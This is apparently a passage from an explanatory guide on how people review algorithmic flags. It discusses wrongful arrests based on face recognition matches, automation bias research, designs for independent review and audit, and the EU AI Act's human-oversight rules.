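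Police officers who respond to live alerts are in some ways closer to the students in the simulator. They have seconds to decide, have other things to watch, and can't read a file first. But the simulator's numbers don't transfer directly, because its students weren't responsible for a real person and its aid was right 94% of the time. Field research cited by Lee and colleagues found considerable resistance to algorithms in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Where staff did adopt the tools, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the work. If an officer ignores an alert and doesn't record it, the override isn't counted, so police records can overstate how often officers defer.

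A manager can plan with both a pessimistic and an optimistic guess. The Allegheny workers sent 57% of the reports with a wrong mandatory label to investigation, and the cadets gave up a correct answer perhaps 11% of the time. Applied to the 999 wrong flags in the opening example, those rates would leave about 570 or 110 innocent people under investigation. An agency should plan for the higher number until it has measured its own reviewers.

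## Checking a face match before an arrest

Police who have a picture of a suspect but no name can search a database for similar faces. The person they find may be the culprit or an innocent lookalike, and officers have to work out which before they arrest anyone. In the wrongful arrests known so far, police mostly relied on a second look at the same face by an officer or a witness and didn't check whether the person could have been at the scene.

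### From a picture to a warrant

Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing the police over his arrest in August 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents him, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the search from the first picture to the warrant. No court has yet tested these allegations.

A search starts with a *probe image*, the picture of the person police want to identify. In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was at an angle to the camera and partly in shadow. The investigating officer sent the pictures to other police agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face recognition program.

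A face recognition program lists the faces in its database that look most like the probe image. Each candidate gets a *similarity score*, which measures how close its numerical template is to the probe's. The list may contain hundreds of faces, so someone, usually an analyst, has to choose which candidate, if any, to pass on. The sergeant told the investigating officer that the search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon alleges that the message mentioned neither the other candidates nor the poor quality of the pictures.

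The officer called Dillon the same day. Dillon says he replied that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never visited Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer said he was convinced Dillon was the man. In January 2024, police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon's and wrote that she was completely sure. That week, a search of licence plate readers found no record of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the day of the incident.

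The officer applied for a warrant six months later, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, he left out the phone call, the plate search, and the manager's statement that the man was a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail on a charge of trying to lure a child, and prosecutors dropped the case 59 days after his arrest.

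### Why somebody always ranks first

The program ranks the faces in its database, so one of them comes first even if the culprit's face isn't there. In that case every candidate is wrong, and the false discovery rate is 100%. Dillon's lawyers mistakenly call this a false positive rate. Even when the culprit is in the database, everyone else on the list is innocent.

A bigger database will usually contain closer lookalikes. Police across Florida share one that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photographs, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). This original complaint stated that the search for Dillon used the shared database, but the amended complaint doesn't name it.

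The chance that two pictures show the same person depends partly on how likely the culprit was to be in the database, which the program has no information about. A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean a 93% chance of a correct match. Suppose that when the culprit is on file, he comes first with a score of at least 93% in 80% of searches, and nobody scores that high in the other 20%. When he isn't on file, someone innocent scores that high in 20% of searches.

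| Share of searches with the culprit on file | Culprit scores at least 93, per 1,000 searches | Innocent person scores at least 93, per 1,000 searches | Chance that a candidate with this score is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% |

The same score from the same program can therefore mean an 80% chance or an 8% chance that the match is correct. A poor probe image makes the score even less informative, because blur and shadow hide the details that distinguish the culprit from a lookalike.

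James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, said that if his force used only face recognition to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". The remark appears in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. Craig's figure was a guess, but it could be right even if the software does extremely well in laboratory tests, because detectives often search with bad pictures for people who may not be on file.

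Repeated searches increase the risk of a false match. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) describes a 2019 armed robbery in New Jersey, after which a state police investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to New York's police, who took new stills from it and found a "possible match". Searching with new stills may find a culprit whom the first search missed, but it may also return a lookalike. If one search in five produces a convincing wrong candidate, three independent searches will produce at least one about 49% of the time. A judge reviewing a warrant application therefore needs to know about the failed searches.

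### When a witness repeats the match

In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU knew of in mid-2026, a witness picked the software's candidate from a photo lineup. Officers tend to treat the witness's pick as independent evidence. But the program selected the candidate for looking like the culprit, and a witness who remembers the culprit is likely to pick the same person for the same reason.

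The design of the lineup can make this worse. Police place the candidate's photograph among *fillers*, photographs of people they know to be innocent, and usually choose fillers that resemble the candidate. If the software found an innocent person, that person is then likely to look more like the culprit than any filler does.

Suppose a witness picks the culprit from six photographs 60% of the time. If the culprit isn't among them, the witness picks somebody half the time. An innocent man whom police suspect because he owns a car like the culprit's looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do, so the witness picks him about 8% of the time. Being picked therefore multiplies the odds of his guilt by about 7. But if software found an innocent man because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and then being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If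 each man had a 20% chance of being guilty before the lineup, being picked raises it to 64% for the car owner but only to 27% for the lookalike.

The restaurant manager was in one way a better witness than most. She said she had seen the man several times before, and people recognise familiar faces much more reliably than strangers' faces. But if he was a regular customer, he was very unlikely to live 300 miles away. The police relied on her choice of photograph but disregarded her statement that she had seen him several times.

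A fairer lineup would use fillers who look as much like the culprit's picture as the candidate does. Police could choose fillers from the same candidate list, after establishing that they could not have committed the crime. Picking the candidate from this lineup would be better evidence, but many witnesses would probably be unable to choose.

### How well people compare strangers' faces

Sometimes police skip the witness and compare the pictures themselves. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this, using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants compared a photograph with similar faces that the software had found in a large database of passport pictures, and decided whether any showed the same person.

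Students checking the software's suggested matches made errors on more than half of the adult faces. This error rate was higher than in earlier studies of face comparison, probably because the software had already filtered out everyone who looked obviously different. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than the students, but highly trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. That result is consistent with the average error rate of about 30% that Dillon's lawyers cite for professional examiners on such tasks.

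People's judgments also change when they know about an earlier decision. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had 376 volunteers rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw a label saying that a computer or a person had already judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels shifted their ratings towards the stated decision, whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person.

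The volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with or without a label. But a "same" label made them more willing to call any pair a match, including pairs that showed different people. An officer who has read "93% match" could therefore study both pictures carefully and still accept a lookalike he would otherwise have rejected.

These experiments tested only the comparison of photographs. In an investigation, a detective can also look for a scar, ask for a better picture or visit the person. In several cases, police made an arrest without doing any of these things.

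### Evidence that could have cleared people

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop in 2018. A face recognition search using a grainy, badly lit still had suggested his driving licence photograph as a match. Police then showed a lineup to a security contractor who had not seen the theft, only the shop's video. Because the contractor was judging the same images as the software, the lineup added almost no new evidence. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. Detectives could have learned by asking him that he had been driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video from his car.

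Angela Lipps was arrested without a check on where she had been during the crimes. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in April and May 2025. In July, US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. Her bank records later showed that she had been more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the thefts.

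Lipps is suing the city and a detective. She alleges that the search used the photograph on the fake card instead of the surveillance footage, and that the detective concealed this. If the search did use the card's photograph, even a correct match might have identified the wrong person, because a thief can put somebody else's photograph on a fake card. She also alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo thought the result wasn't enough to support charges.

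Reports differ on how long Lipps was in jail because some count only part of the time. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and was then held in North Dakota until her release on Christmas Eve. The total is between 146 and 176 days, depending on her arrest date in July, so the six months in the headline of TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) is a slight overstatement.

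In January 2026, police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury in Southampton after a search of the national police database linked him to a CCTV still of a burglar in Milton Keynes, over 100 miles away. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the database picture was more than four years old and came from an earlier wrongful arrest. Once the officers who came to interview Choudhury saw him in person, they quickly agreed that he was not the burglar, but he spent nearly ten hours in custody before police released him.

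A match to a young man needed particular care. Gould cites official test results showing a false positive rate of 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29, compared with 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76. The rates also differed greatly by ethnicity, though they depend on the software's settings.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for allegedly trying to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank. He proved that he had not been there, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He alleges that the detective relied solely on a face match. The detective denies wrongdoing.

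A match is even harder to check when police don't know where it came from. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over fraudulent bank withdrawals in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator had sent the thief's picture to an email list, and someone on it ran a face search and replied with her name. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU write that the investigator mentioned face recognition to police in the first county, but told police in the other two only that she was a suspect in the first. Police there could easily have mistaken the result of one unexplained search for another force's findings.

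### How often this happens

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 known wrongful arrests from face matches in the United States as of June. Osorio is not on the lists the ACLU published that spring and summer, so the number was at least 16 by November. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes another innocent man caught up in a Jacksonville investigation, but calls him only "Nick", so he may already be in the count.

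The true number is probably higher, because people often don't find out that police used the technology. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) used records of more than 1,000 investigations by departments in 15 states. It reported that hundreds of people were arrested after a face search linked them to a crime, and that many never knew about the search. Cases can also take years to emerge. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025.

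Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because the total number of people American police have arrested after a face search is unknown. Florida's shared database alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida, but that figure doesn't show how many led to an arrest. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of a total of 1,600, but only 0.01% of a total of 160,000.

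A second Washington Post investigation, from January 2025, looked at how police checked their matches. According to the text in the AI Incident Database, 40 agencies supplied records of cases that had led to arrests. Records from 17 of them were too vague to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Nearly two thirds of the other 23 had arrested people without independent evidence. Florence, the town whose police arrested Osorio, had made arrests without such evidence in four cases.

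The two-thirds figure counts departments that made at least one arrest without corroboration, so the share of arrests that lacked it may be different. Not all of these arrests were mistakes, since one of the four people in Florence pleaded guilty. But the findings show that the practice was common among the departments with usable records, and that officers didn't have to be unusually careless to do it.

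### What police gain from face searches

The main argument for face searches is that police often have a video of a crime and no other lead. New York's police department reported 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murder cases and 66 rape cases. Some of those searches must have given detectives a useful name. An early lead can also spare witnesses and innocent suspects a longer investigation.

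But the figures don't show how many of the 2,510 candidates were guilty, or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. The department also said at the time that it knew of no false arrest from a face match in the city. In April 2025, however, its officers arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* responded to the Post's findings by blaming the officers instead of the software. The article is largely right about the cases here, since ordinary detective work could have prevented each arrest. Witnesses also picked innocent people from lineups long before face recognition existed. But the software gives officers the name of a lookalike in another state whom they would otherwise never have heard of, so a force that uses it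 needs stronger checks than it had before.

### Rules against relying on a match

Several forces already had rules that should have prevented these arrests. A written order in Jacksonville Beach has described face matches as "strictly investigative leads" since 2022. Osorio says Florence's policy was similar, and English police guidance also treats matches only as leads. The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose sergeant had reported the 93% match, said that if an officer offered only a face match as grounds for an arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

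The order in Jacksonville Beach failed partly because it didn't specify what else an officer needed. Dillon alleges that it didn't require any particular corroborating evidence or a supervisor's review before an officer applied for a warrant. An officer could therefore treat a photo lineup as enough. Lipps says Fargo had no policy.

Detroit adopted a more specific rule when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Police there may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup. After a match, they also need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a lineup. The settlement also provided for training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Indiana state law has a similar rule on arrests. At least 20 other jurisdictions ban police from using face recognition,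 but a ban also deprives police of correct leads.

None of the arrests in the ACLU's 2026 lists is known to have happened in Detroit after the settlement. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules work. Detroit had three known cases in the five years before the settlement, and at that rate there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none in the next two years even if nothing had changed. A recent case also might not be public yet.

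Courts are also beginning to set limits. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, writing that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also denied the detective *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and it doesn't bind other courts.

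The Kentucky ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. In 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her from a lineup after a face match. In August 2025 a federal judge in Detroit dismissed her lawsuit, holding that her lawyer had not shown that police lacked *probable cause*, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief to the court that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. A court that accepts such a lineup as corroboration would still allow many of the arrests that Detroit's rules now prohibit.

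Judges can enforce these rules only if they know about the search. Meredith thought a warrant would probably not have been issued had the detective "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The Public Justice Center reports that a Maryland appeals court reversed another man's conviction after prosecutors disclosed a face search late and could not name the program. ABC15 reports that a Phoenix detective did not tell a grand jury about a face search, and that a judge found the testimony misleading and sent the case back.

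### What to look for before requesting a warrant

An officer who has a match should look for evidence that would exist even if the software had never named the person. Some of that evidence may take time to obtain. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. If a case is urgent, officers can speak to the matched person or make discreet enquiries while they wait.

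The officer should also weigh how strongly each finding points towards or away from the candidate. The plate search in Dillon's case was only moderate evidence in his favour, because plate readers record only the cars that pass them, and he could have travelled another way. The manager's description of a regular customer was much stronger evidence. If the checks find nothing in either direction, the officer still has only a resemblance, which is not enough for an arrest.

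| Question | Evidence to seek | Where it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the match come from? | The original video, the full candidate list with scores, and any failed searches | Dillon, Lipps, Kimberlee Williams |
| Could the person have been there? | The person's own account, then work, bank, phone and travel records | Robert Williams, Lipps, Osorio |
| Does the rest of the body fit? | Height, weight, scars, tattoos, pregnancy, and a recent photograph | Dillon, Woodruff, Trevis Williams |
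| Did the culprit leave another trace? | Fingerprints, DNA, payment details, online orders, names on cheques | Parks, Dillon, Kimberlee Williams |
| Does anything besides the face link the person to the crime? | Stolen goods, unexplained money, or contact with the victim | Lipps |
| What did witnesses say before they saw any photographs? | First statements, including facts that count against the match | Dillon |

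## Designing a review that can overturn a flag

Evidence that clears a person helps only if a reviewer looks at it and is free to act on it. Robert Dillon alleges that the officer in his case had such evidence and left it out of the warrant application. An agency can make such failures less likely by organising its review like this:

1. The reviewer opens the original records, without seeing the flag or the score, and writes down a provisional decision.
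2. The screen then shows the reason for the flag and how often such flags have been right in past audits.
3. The reviewer confirms the flag, sets it aside or asks for more evidence, and gives a short reason in every case.
4. Before a harsh response, a second reviewer goes through the same steps without knowing what the first one decided.
5. The queue also contains some unflagged cases and some old flags that the agency knows were wrong.
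6. Auditors fully investigate a random sample of both confirmed flags and overrides.

### Deciding before seeing the flag

A reviewer who sees a flag first may look for reasons to agree with it. Writing down an answer before seeing the flag makes the reviewer face any disagreement. Psychologists call a step that interrupts quick judgement a *cognitive forcing function*. Doctors use similar steps, such as a checklist or a pause before they settle on a diagnosis.

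Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online crowd workers. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI offered suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

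| | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Answering first, waiting or clicking | 27% | 57% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly, but people without AI still did far better on those questions. The three steps didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay.

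Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient, compared with 67% of those who faced a forcing step. That gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, the forcing steps also led people to reject some good advice.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the system's precision. If reviewers of 1,000 flags behaved like these participants, at a precision of 8% a forcing step would lead them to overturn about 175 more wrong flags and about four more correct ones. At 99%, they would overturn about two more wrong flags and about 50 more correct ones.

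Participants found the forcing steps more complex, and those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. The benefit was somewhat uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without one. For everyone else, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

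A benefits official has more time and more at stake than a crowd worker judging a plate of food, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The main drawback in an office is that staff have to read each file from the beginning. They also have to see some unflagged files, because otherwise they would know that the system had flagged every file in the queue. Britain's welfare department already does this with its requests for benefit advances. An analyst can't judge a face match without seeing the candidate's picture, but the agency can at least hide the scores and the ranking.

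### Precision and reasons on the screen

After making a provisional decision, the reviewer needs to know how much weight to give the flag. A statement such as "In last year's audit, 35 of 100 flags like this were right" is easy to understand and unlikely to be mistaken for a similarity score. "Like this" should mean flags with similar scores from the same office, since the base rate may differ elsewhere.

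The experiments give only indirect support for showing this number. One version of the meal task showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure, and participants did no better than with an explanation alone. But that percentage was the AI's confidence in its own answer, not an audited record of how often it was right. The West Point cadets took account of how well their adviser had been tested, but Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it.

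A precision figure should help most when it is low, because reviewers then know they should reject many flags. A figure of 99% will encourage them to confirm flags. The agency also has to keep auditing, since an outdated figure could mislead staff more than no figure.

The reasons an AI gives can also mislead. In the meal experiment, the AI erred by overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful reader could have spotted the missing one by comparing the list with the picture. Only 8% found the right ingredient. The experiment didn't test suggestions without explanations, so it can't show that the explanation itself increased trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite other research in which explanations did increase trust, apparently because people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

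A reason for a flag is most useful when the reviewer can check it against a record. "High risk: irregular income, recent move" encourages agreement because it gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. A better reason would be "The employer reported €26,000 for the year and the claimant reported nothing from July to December; check the payslips for those months", because the reviewer could find that it is wrong. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for hiring software, suggests showing several possible answers instead of one. After a face search, an analyst would then see several possible matches and have to consider that none of them is the culprit.

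### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's view

Suppose 400 of 1,000 flags are wrong, a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and the agency acts only if two reviewers confirm a flag. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, 100 wrong flags get through, compared with 200 under a single reviewer. If both miss the same wrong flags, 200 still get through. The second check also loses some correct flags. If each reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the 600 correct flags, one reviewer loses 30 and two independent reviewers lose about 59.

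A second reviewer who knows the first one's decision is likely to lean towards it, just as the volunteers who compared labelled pairs of faces leaned towards the labels. Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone, but they worked together, so that result is weak evidence about reviewers who work separately.

Deleting a name from the file doesn't hide the first decision if the second reviewer receives only cases that the first one confirmed. The agency also has to send through some cleared cases and pay for the extra time. At ten minutes a flag, fully reviewing 1,000 flags a second time takes about 167 hours. An agency can reasonably reserve a full second review for cases that could end in an arrest, a lost benefit or a finding of fraud.

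The two reviewers' mistakes will be more independent if they use different evidence. One could read the file while the other phones the employer.

### Test cases in the queue

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many weapons they miss. An agency can test its reviewers the same way by mixing into their cases old flags that a full investigation has shown to be wrong, with names and other identifying details changed.

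Adding test flags that are known to be wrong is most valuable when the system is precise. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 flags a week and normally sees one wrong flag. Adding one test flag each workday raises that to about six, and produces 50 test results in ten weeks. If the reviewer caught 30 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Pooling results from ten reviewers would reduce the margin for their overall catch rate to about four points.

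Test cases can also directly measure how much reviewers defer to a flag. Suppose an agency gives reviewers 200 files of people it knows to be innocent, 100 with a flag and 100 without. If reviewers send 45 of the flagged files and 15 of the unflagged files to investigation, the flag accounts for a difference of 30 percentage points, plus or minus about 12.

The tests in this example take up about 5% of the reviewers' time. They can also fail if staff learn to recognise them, for instance by their old dates. The agency should tell reviewers that the queue contains tests, and its software must stop test cases from producing letters to real people.

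### Minutes per flag

A reviewer with two minutes for each flag can't open the original records, even if the procedure requires it. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, Ford School, 2025).

An agency can work out how many flags its staff can handle from the time a proper check takes. If three reviewers each have 25 hours a week and a check takes 20 minutes, they can review 225 flags a week. If the system raises 600, they have only seven and a half minutes for each. The agency then has to hire five more reviewers or raise the threshold until the system produces about 225 flags a week. Raising the threshold misses more offenders, but without either change, the agency would be claiming checks that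 its staff didn't have time to do properly.

In the meal experiment, a compulsory wait helped about as much as answering first, but some people will spend the wait looking at their phones. A log of which records the reviewer opened is therefore better evidence of a check than the time spent. If reviewers make most decisions in 40 seconds and never open a payslip, they aren't reviewing the flags.

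### Freedom to disagree

Reviewers who expect trouble for clearing a guilty person will confirm flags they don't believe. According to a FedScoop commentary, a reviewer can technically satisfy a rule on human involvement without having the information or institutional support to challenge the system.

The agency should ask for the same amount of explanation whether a reviewer confirms a flag or rejects it. It should judge staff by how often audits find their decisions correct, not by how often they agree with the software, and it should not discipline anyone who rejects a flag in good faith and turns out to be wrong. A quota for rejections would be as harmful as a quota for confirmations, because staff could meet it by rejecting flags at random.

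The American university admissions officers who were barely swayed by scores had this kind of freedom. Lee and colleagues explain that the software showed each applicant's score as a number from 1 to 10, and that no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone. The experiment didn't compare this arrangement with a stricter one, so it can't show that freedom was the reason the scores had so little effect.

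The freedom to override a flag is useful when reviewers have information the software lacks. Lee and colleagues also describe a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which student advisers worked with an algorithm, and about two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information it lacked. But they also cite research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Allowing people to override therefore doesn't ensure that they will override the right cases, and Kentucky's judges used their freedom in a way that increased racial disparities.

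### Comparing overrides with audited errors

An agency can find out whether its review is real by comparing the *override rate*, the share of flags that reviewers set aside, with the false discovery rate from an audit. Suppose the audit shows that 40% of 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers set aside 50. Even if all 50 overrides were correct, at least 350 wrong flags passed. In general,

wrong flags that pass ≥ number of flags × (false discovery rate − override rate)

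The audit has to cover the software's flags before anyone has reviewed them. If it covered a random 400 of them, the false discovery rate would be 40% plus or minus about five percentage points, so at least 300 wrong flags probably passed review, and sampling error couldn't plausibly explain the review's failure.

A high override rate doesn't prove that a review has worked, although one that is too low can prove that it has failed. If 400 flags are wrong, reviewers could overturn exactly 400 but include some correct flags and miss some of the wrong ones.

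| How reviewers choose | Flags set aside | Wrong flags caught | Right flags lost | Wrong flags that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm almost everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 350 |
| Pick at random | 400 | 160 | 240 | 240 |
| Follow a misleading clue | 400 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Make no mistakes | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

If reviewers confirm flags at random, 60% of the confirmed flags are right, the same share as before the review. Fewer innocent people are investigated, but a lottery would achieve that for less money. German passenger-screening staff set aside about 59% of flagged cases, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they picked the right ones.

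To find out, auditors have to investigate a sample of confirmed flags and a sample of overridden ones, without knowing which are which. Suppose reviewers override 200 of 1,000 flags. The auditors examine 100 of the overridden flags and find that 80 were wrong. They also examine 200 of the 800 confirmed flags and find that 60 were wrong. These samples imply that 160 of all the overridden flags and 240 of all the confirmed ones were wrong. The reviewers therefore caught 40% of the wrong flags, and they lost 40 right ones, or about 7% of all the right flags. The review helps, but it raises precision only from 60% to 70%.

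The agency should make the same comparison for each group of people and, where there are enough cases, each reviewer.

### Does mandatory oversight excuse bad systems?

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and argues that they make matters worse in two ways. Overseers mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the requirement gives the public a false sense of security. It also makes a flawed system look acceptable, because officials can answer any criticism by saying a human makes the final decision.

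Requiring human review also shifts blame. If a wrong flag leads to harm, the agency that bought the system and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer who confirmed it. Green's example is Detroit, where the police blamed poor investigative work for a wrongful arrest that had begun with a face match. The detectives had done a poor job, but managers decide how good the software has to be, how long a reviewer gets and what happens to someone who disagrees. If managers allow two minutes a flag and 350 wrong flags pass, they bear most of the responsibility.

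Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to approve both through a democratic process.

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and still point to Allegheny County, where workers' decisions roughly halved the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. In their view, oversight can work if the law requires tested results, not just a human reviewer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that an office has a trained reviewer and a working override button even if nobody there ever overrides the system.

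The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what should happen while nobody knows whether a review works. Green would keep the system switched off. Someone more optimistic could reply that the old way of choosing cases may be worse, and that an agency can learn how reviewers behave only by letting them work. An agency can meet most of that objection by running a silent pilot, in which reviewers judge real flags and auditors check their decisions, but nothing happens to the people flagged. Green's position is stronger when the response to a flag is harsh, because an agency that starts with an untested review is experimenting on people who can lose their income or liberty. One good test isn't enough, since reviewers may become less careful once the system seems to work.

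### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include face identification and many systems that authorities use to decide on benefits. The Act does not cover fixed rules like Robodebt's.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with training and enough authority. The paper also reports that, under draft Commission guidelines, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output.

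The rules are stricter for *remote biometric identification*, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. An authority may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate. Those are the main uses of the technology, so the exemption could remove much of the protection, although a police force can't exempt itself without such a law.

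The word "separately" suggests two independent checks, but the article doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer. The two-person rule also doesn't apply to fraud scores.

These requirements are not yet binding. Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it.

| System | When Article 14 applies |
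|---|---|
| Systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as face identification and benefits decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI covered by EU product safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits office that introduces a risk score in 2026 and does not change its design could therefore wait until August 2030. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

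Even when it applies, Article 14 won't require reviewers to catch any particular share of wrong flags. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes a checklist with questions about whether the interface reduces automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case. These questions are sensible, but an agency could answer yes to both while its reviewers confirmed every flag. To know whether it meets the law's purpose, an agency still needs test cases and audits.

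### When no review is good enough

If the rule that produces the flags is invalid, as income averaging was, giving reviewers more time and a second opinion will not fix the problem. The agency has to give them other evidence or stop using the rule.

Volume can also make review impossible. If a message scanner wrongly flagged a million innocent messages a day, about 2,100 people would have to work eight hours a day to spend one minute on each. The reviewers would also be reading a million private messages a day, which is a harm in itself.

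If a flag stops payments automatically, a later review can't prevent the harm. The agency has to review the flag before payments stop or choose a milder automatic response.

In other cases, an agency can decide from the numbers. Suppose it wants to stop benefits based on flags that pass review, and requires 95% of those flags to be right. If 600 of its 1,000 flags are right and reviewers wrongly reject 10% of those, 540 remain. No more than 28 wrong flags may then pass, so reviewers must catch about 93% of the 400 wrong ones. If tests show that they catch 40%, no small change to the screen will raise that to 93%. The agency can still use the flags to ask people for documents, but it must not stop anyone's benefit because of them.

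Finally, a review can only establish whether a flag is right. It can't make it lawful to single people out by nationality, or fair to demand €9,000 over a €270 error. Green wants to prohibit uses that oversight cannot make acceptable, and an agency should decide whether its own use is one of them before it spends money on reviewers.

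## Reporting errors and correcting them

Even a careful review lets some wrong flags through. The agency should publish how many, because the people it flags and the politicians who fund the system cannot count them themselves.

### A one-page report

The figures below are invented for a benefits office that screens 200,000 people in a year. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Everyone | Citizens | Non-citizens |
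|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 200,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
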